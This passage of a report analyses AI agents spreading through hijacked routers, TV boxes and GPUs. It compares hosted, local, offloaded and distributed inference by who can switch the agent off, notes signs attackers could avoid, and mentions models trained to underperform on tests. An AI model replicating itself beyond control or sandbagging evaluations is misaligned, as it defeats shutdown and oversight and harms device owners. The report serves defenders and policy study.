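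Botnets are starting to include agents too. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a botnet that is built around an AI agent and spreads between machines running Docker, a program for packaging and running other software. CARBONATO comes closer than any other known case to the AI botnet that Zhou and Freeman have in mind. But Docker runs mainly on servers and developers' computers, which usually have far more memory than a TV box, and human operators still give the botnet orders through the messaging app Telegram.

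Cisco Talos and the malware analysis company Joe Security have also reported AI features in the software that operators use to direct infected machines. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) describes one such system that Talos saw in use, and Joe Security's *ToxNetV2* describes an "AI-assisted botnet controller". An AI-assisted controller can give a botnet of very weak devices some of the benefits of a model, since one machine does the reasoning and the rest follow simple instructions.

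### Stolen access and unprotected model servers

The operator of an agent on a weak device can use a good model without paying for it by stealing access. SecurityBrief US reports that in one case Google investigated, an intruder got into a company's cloud account, turned on its AI services and requested more GPU capacity. The company would have paid for the computing. Google says it disrupted several such campaigns by disabling accounts.

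Criminals can also buy illicit access to commercial models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May report describes professional services that help them get around usage limits and stay anonymous. In February, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that a model advertised to criminals as independent relied on commercial AI services. Criminals who believe they are using an independent model may therefore still depend on AI companies.

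Privately run models are harder to cut off. In January 2026, SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys reported that about 175,000 computers in 130 countries were running models through Ollama and were open to anyone on the internet. They counted every machine they saw over 293 days, including some they saw only briefly, so fewer were available at any one time. Many were probably ordinary PCs running small models.

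If one in a hundred of these machines had a GPU that could serve ten agents, as those in the Toronto experiment did, and all of them were online at once, they could serve about 17,500 agents. No AI company could shut them all down, because each machine has a different owner, but the owners or their internet providers could disconnect them one at a time.

Criminals have already taken over machines like these, but not always to use their AI models. *A Botnet Used Poetry To Mine Crypto From Over 3,000 Servers* (Kenney, 2026) describes a botnet that hijacked AI servers to mine cryptocurrency. Its operators evidently expected to earn more from mining than from running agents on the servers.

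### Has a model run on a hijacked device?

No known public report up to early December 2026 shows a language model running on a hijacked router, camera or TV box. In October, *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, 2026) still described this as something that might happen soon. The lack of reports is good evidence against large-scale use but much weaker evidence against small trials.

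Researchers do examine some infected devices. The security company Synthient and the Motion Picture Association, which represents Hollywood studios, bought popular TV boxes and took them apart, including some of the kinds that Kimwolf infected. Krebs on Security, reporting on their work and Google's, lists proxy software and advertising fraud modules but no language models.

Researchers are also looking for malware that runs its own model. Cisco Talos released a search tool called CAIRN in September 2026. One of its filters looks for traces of programs used to run models locally (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*). *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Talos has applied the tool to malware dating back to July 2025.

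But CAIRN can only search files that somebody has already collected. Companies run security software on their PCs that sends suspicious files to analysts, whereas few people run such software on a camera or a TV box. The owner may notice only that the device is slow, and then restart it, which removes some kinds of malware along with the evidence.

A few examinations can't rule out rare cases either. If researchers examine a random sample of infected devices and find no model on any of them, the largest share that could plausibly have one (at 95% confidence) is roughly:

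largest plausible share ≈ 3 ÷ number of devices examined

If researchers checked 300 random devices from a botnet and found no AI model on any of them, up to 1% of the botnet's devices could still have one, or 20,000 devices in a botnet of 2 million. The samples researchers actually study are less informative than random ones because researchers tend to buy the best-known boxes.

A large deployment would be hard to hide for other reasons too. Sending an 800 MB model to 2 million devices would take 1.6 million GB of traffic, and running it would keep each device's processor busy and hot. When investigators seized control servers, they would probably have found the model files or instructions to download them. An attacker who tried a model on a few dozen devices would leave far fewer traces.

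Discovery can also take a long time. MalTerminal was announced nearly two years after the latest date it could have been written, and the new version of Kimwolf ran for about six months before Bada's report. The best small models are only a few months old, so if someone had put one on hijacked boxes in autumn 2026, the public might not know yet.

But criminals have little financial reason to do so. The research group XLab estimates that GreedyRat earns about $70,000 a month, according to ThreatRoundup's *GreedyRat Turns Cheap Android TV Boxes Into a Bandwidth Black Market* (2026). That is about 16 cents per device if divided among the 450,000 devices on one of its accounts, or 11 cents if divided among the 660,000 device addresses that XLab collected. Fifteen boxes would therefore earn $1.60 to $2.40 a month as proxies. If they instead ran Gemma 4 26B at the speed Anthropic measured, they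 would produce about a million tokens a month, which a hosted service would typically sell for less than a dollar. An attacker would have to care more about having a model that no company can switch off than about the lost proxy income.

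## Expert estimates of the harm, and what defenders can do

There seems to be no published estimate of the damage that agents on hijacked TV boxes or cameras could do. The closest thing is a small survey about an AI-enabled worm that destroys data on ordinary computers.

### The GovAI survey

Halstead and Righetti, researchers at the AI policy organisation GovAI, surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) for *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026). Of the 33 people they invited, eight experts and 13 superforecasters took part in July and August 2025. A second round that winter drew 13 superforecasters but only four experts, and covered only how able and willing different attackers were.

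The survey's scenario involved "elite exploits". An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and an elite one lets an attacker remotely gain at least administrator rights, needs no action by the victim, and works on more than 10 million machines. The two big worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, both used exploits of this kind that had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

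Respondents had to assume that an open-weight frontier AI model with no safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work. There are very roughly 10,000 to 100,000 hackers at that level, so 2,500 to 25,000 people would gain an ability that few have today.

| Median answer for 2026 | No further AI progress | With the assumed ability |
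|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing $10 billion or more, experts | about 12% | 41% |
| Chance of a worm causing $10 billion or more, superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The estimated chance of a $10 billion worm roughly tripled, and Halstead and Righetti say expected damage rose two- to fivefold. They find the $10 billion and $15 billion starting figures implausible because past worms of this type have cost only about $1 billion a year on average. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that no other data-damaging worm since 2009 has reached $1 billion.

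Rare catastrophes probably explain much of the gap. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected damage. Nobody has the data to distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance. The ratios are more trustworthy than the dollar figures, since a respondent who overestimates catastrophic damage probably does so in both columns.

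The researchers also built the risk up from its parts. They divided attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and estimated for each class:

chance of an attack (p) = chance of being able × chance of being willing

They then combined the classes:

chance of any attack = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₅)

expected damage = chance of any attack × damage from the attack

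Suppose each class had a 3% chance of attacking in a given year. The chance of any attack would be 14%, and if an attack caused $10 billion in damage, the expected damage would be $1.4 billion. If AI raised just one class's chance to 30%, the chance of any attack would rise to 38% and the expected damage to $3.8 billion. Using the survey's estimates and their own, Halstead and Righetti calculated that the assumed ability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm alone.

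The eight experts surveyed mostly agreed on the rough size of the risk and on what holds attackers back, and most saw elite exploits as the main obstacle. But with so few experts, one or two different answers could move the median a lot. The researchers also chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study. The groups disagreed about which attackers the danger would come from.

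The median respondents expected AI to reach the assumed level between 2029 and 2032. Halstead and Righetti now consider those forecasts conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, did so 181 times.

### How far the estimates apply to cheap devices

The survey had no questions about low-power devices, and it excluded botnets and worms that change their own code after release. In its scenario, attackers use AI before the attack and the finished worm doesn't need to carry a model, so the answers don't depend on how much memory a device such as a TV box has.

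A worm on cheap devices could spread without a sophisticated exploit. Mirai got into hundreds of thousands of devices by using their factory passwords, and the Toronto worm used known weaknesses.

It would probably also do less damage per machine, because a camera or TV box holds little data worth destroying. Halstead and Righetti think botnets generally have less potential for harm than data-damaging worms, since the cost of a denial-of-service attack depends heavily on the target. The number of infections alone is a poor measure of harm. The Conficker worm of 2008 infected about 10 million computers, but its creators never used them for a major attack because they feared prosecution.

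An off-switch can limit the harm a worm does. WannaCry contained one by accident, which halted the attack after seven hours. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the worst versions of the 2017 worms could have cost around $100 billion.

### Comparing the four arrangements

Whether an AI agent has such a switch depends on where its model runs. The table compares the four arrangements, using the earlier example of a 50,000-token task.

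| Arrangement | Who can stop the agent | What defenders could notice | Time to generate 50,000 tokens | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted commercial model | the AI company | small text queries to an AI service | 17 minutes at 50 tokens a second | fees, or stolen access |
| Local inference | the device's owner | one large download, then a hot and busy processor | 3 to 7 hours for a 1B to 2B model on a Raspberry Pi 4 | preparing the model for the device, and 11 to 16 cents a month in lost proxy income |
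| Offloaded inference | the owner of the machine with the model | many devices querying one machine, whose GPU is busy | minutes, if the GPU isn't overloaded | finding and keeping a machine with a GPU |
| Distributed inference | the owner of any device in the group, unless a spare takes over | large downloads, steady traffic between devices and busy processors | 36 hours for a 26B model on fifteen TV boxes | fifteen devices per agent, and $1.60 to $2.40 a month in lost proxy income |

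With local or distributed inference, an AI company can't cut the agent off, but the agent is weaker, slower or both. These approaches also require moving much more data than using a company's hosted model. An agent that resent its whole history to that model at each of 100 steps would send about 1.5 million tokens in total, or roughly 6 MB of text. PrismML's ternary 8B model is a 2.2 GB file, more than 350 times as much.

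Distributed inference adds network traffic for as long as the agent runs. If each TV box sent 13 KB per token, as in Chen and colleagues' test of a 30B model, it would send about 5 KB a second at the speed Anthropic measured, or 650 MB over the whole task. That is a small amount, but a TV box wouldn't ordinarily exchange messages with fourteen others for a day and a half. If the box already works as a proxy, the traffic it relays for strangers could easily hide these messages.

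Offloaded inference is the most practical arrangement for an attacker who wants a capable model without involving an AI company. Its weakness is the machine with the GPU, which is valuable and more likely than a camera to have security software and an attentive owner. The Toronto experiment had about ten copies of the worm per GPU, so losing one GPU would stall about ten agents unless they could reach another.

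Guan and colleagues argue that hijacked hardware reduces the attacker's marginal cost to zero, which would make every connected machine worth attacking. The attacker doesn't pay for the hardware or electricity, but running an agent on a hijacked GPU means giving up the money it could earn by mining cryptocurrency, so the computing isn't entirely free.

### Defences

Most of the useful defences work whether or not the malware uses an AI model. Removing default logins would have kept out Mirai, and closing debug ports would have kept out the worm in Anthropic's test.

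Patching helps in proportion to how many devices get the patch. If each copy of a worm would otherwise make R new ones, the share of devices that defenders have to secure to bring that number down to one is:

share to secure = 1 − 1 ÷ R

If R is 3, securing two-thirds of the devices is enough to stop the worm. When attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, owners patched more than 92% of the servers within 23 days. That level of patching would stop a worm with an R of up to 12. An AI worm is harder to stop because it can try other weaknesses. If each device had three weaknesses, and owners fixed each of them 92% of the time, only 78% of devices would be fully secure. That would stop the worm only if R were below about 4.5.

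Exchange servers are also an optimistic comparison, because companies run them and knew they were under attack, while few people think about updating a camera. Automatic updates can solve this problem. When Microsoft changed the default update settings in Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with up-to-date software rose from 5% to 90%.

Defenders need to act faster than they used to. Guan and colleagues say the Toronto worm could exploit a newly published flaw within hours. They recommend that organisations use AI to look for weaknesses in their own networks, automate patch checking and remove software they don't need.

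Zhou and Freeman expect a worm to grow slowly on cheap devices, but this gives defenders time only if they notice the worm early. A worm that doubles every three days would grow about 200-fold in the 23 days that the Exchange patches took.

Network segmentation means dividing a network so that a hijacked machine can reach only a few others. Every machine in the Toronto test could reach every other, and Guan and colleagues think even basic segmentation would have limited the worm substantially, though they didn't test this. Suppose the 33 machines had been split into three separate groups of 11. At the worm's average success rate of 32% per attempt, one attempt on each of the other ten machines in its group would still produce about three new copies. Segmentation would therefore mainly confine such a worm to one group, not stop it from spreading there.

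Segmentation can also cut weak devices off from a model running on another machine. A camera that can't contact the office workstations can't send queries to a GPU in one of them, but it could still use a GPU elsewhere on the internet unless the network blocks that connection too.

Guan and colleagues list several signs of their worm that defenders could monitor. Its copies reported back over unusual network ports, added their own login keys to machines and tried the same stolen passwords in many places. A future attacker could avoid all of these. Unusual traffic from cheap devices may be a longer-lasting sign, because these devices normally make few kinds of connections. A camera, for example, normally contacts a few fixed addresses, so a router could block its connections to any others, which would be impractical for a laptop. But someone has to set up the blocking, and most households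 won't.

Owners of some devices can only disconnect or replace them. When a manufacturer has stopped issuing updates, the owner cannot fix a new flaw, and the TV boxes in the XCPE botnet loaded malware the first time they were switched on.

### Device-security law

Governments have begun to make manufacturers responsible for some of this. The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to consumer devices since April 2024. It bans default passwords that are easy to guess or the same on every unit. It also requires manufacturers to provide a contact for reporting flaws and to state how long they will supply security updates, though it sets no minimum period. The password rule may do little to protect devices with a debug port that requires no password.

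The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further but takes effect in stages. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. They include secure default settings and security updates, normally for at least five years.

These laws will take years to change which devices are in people's homes. The EU's main requirements mostly don't cover products that were on the market before the deadline, and owners can keep old boxes for as long as they work. Both laws also rely on manufacturers to comply, and those that sell off-brand boxes with preinstalled malware are unlikely to do so.

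### Do compute thresholds miss small models?

Some AI rules apply only to models whose training took a large amount of computing. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A standard estimate for an ordinary language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a 27B model on 30 trillion tokens would take about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, half the threshold. Reaching the threshold would take about 62 trillion tokens for that model and more than 200 trillion for an 8B model. A model small enough for a cheap device is therefore very unlikely to qualify on training compute alone.

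Puri argues that this leaves a serious gap. He simulated disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns using models with under 30 billion parameters, and found that nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Ten second-hand Nvidia V100 GPUs, which together cost a few thousand dollars, would have been enough for any of them. But he assumed the models were good enough for these campaigns, and none of the campaigns involved an agent that breaks into computers. A V100 is a data-centre chip, so his "low-compute" hardware is far more powerful than a TV box.

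Lowering the thresholds enough to stop the campaigns would also stop much legitimate research and business. In Puri's comparison, ordinary work such as predicting protein structures and training recommendation systems needed more computing than the campaigns did.

Supporters of compute rules reply that the rules at least limit how far an attacker can scale up. That argument is reasonable for attackers who buy or rent chips, but weaker for botnet operators, who steal computing power from people who bought it legally. Still, the known malware that uses AI mostly relies on large commercial models, so rules for those models remain relevant. The gap in the EU Act is also only partial, because the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent.

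### Open-weight models

Puri suggests judging models by what they can do, and Guan and colleagues call for rigorous, transparent evaluation of both open and closed models. For open-weight models, one such test would check whether a model can copy itself to an ordinary device and start running there. The argument for testing before release is that the developer can't recall an open-weight model afterwards.

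Such a test would be hard to do well. General benchmark scores are a poor substitute, as Palisade's results suggest. A test that leaves out helpful software or notes from earlier copies could make a model look safer than it is. Testers would also need to try compressed versions and versions without refusals, because attackers will use them. Puri adds that tests go out of date quickly and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them.

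A model that failed the replication test could still help a criminal who wrote the installer and left only the decisions to the model, so testers would also have to measure how much a model helps people, as the GovAI scenario does.

The case for open models is strong. Anyone can study them, and nearly all the measurements of compression and small-board performance above depended on open weights. People can run them at home without sending private data to a company, and a small organisation can use one to check its own network. Halstead and Righetti note that unrestricted release gives defenders as well as attackers full use of a model's ability to find flaws. Withholding a model may also achieve little if similar ones are already public, so only the harm that its release would add should count against it.

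The median respondent in the GovAI survey nevertheless thought restrictions would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm. The survey covered two alternatives to unrestricted open release. Companies could either keep their models private and train them to refuse harmful requests, or give selected defenders four months of unrestricted access before making the weights public. Respondents disagreed widely about how much either would help. Some pointed out that skilled attackers could steal a private model or get around its refusals, and several doubted that four months was long enough to fix the flaws defenders would find. A head start would help even less with TV boxes and cameras that never receive updates.

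Even a reliable test would not settle how much risk is acceptable. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses a threshold of $1 billion in economic harm, while OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion. A worm as costly as NotPetya would count as catastrophic under SB 53 but not under OpenAI's standard.
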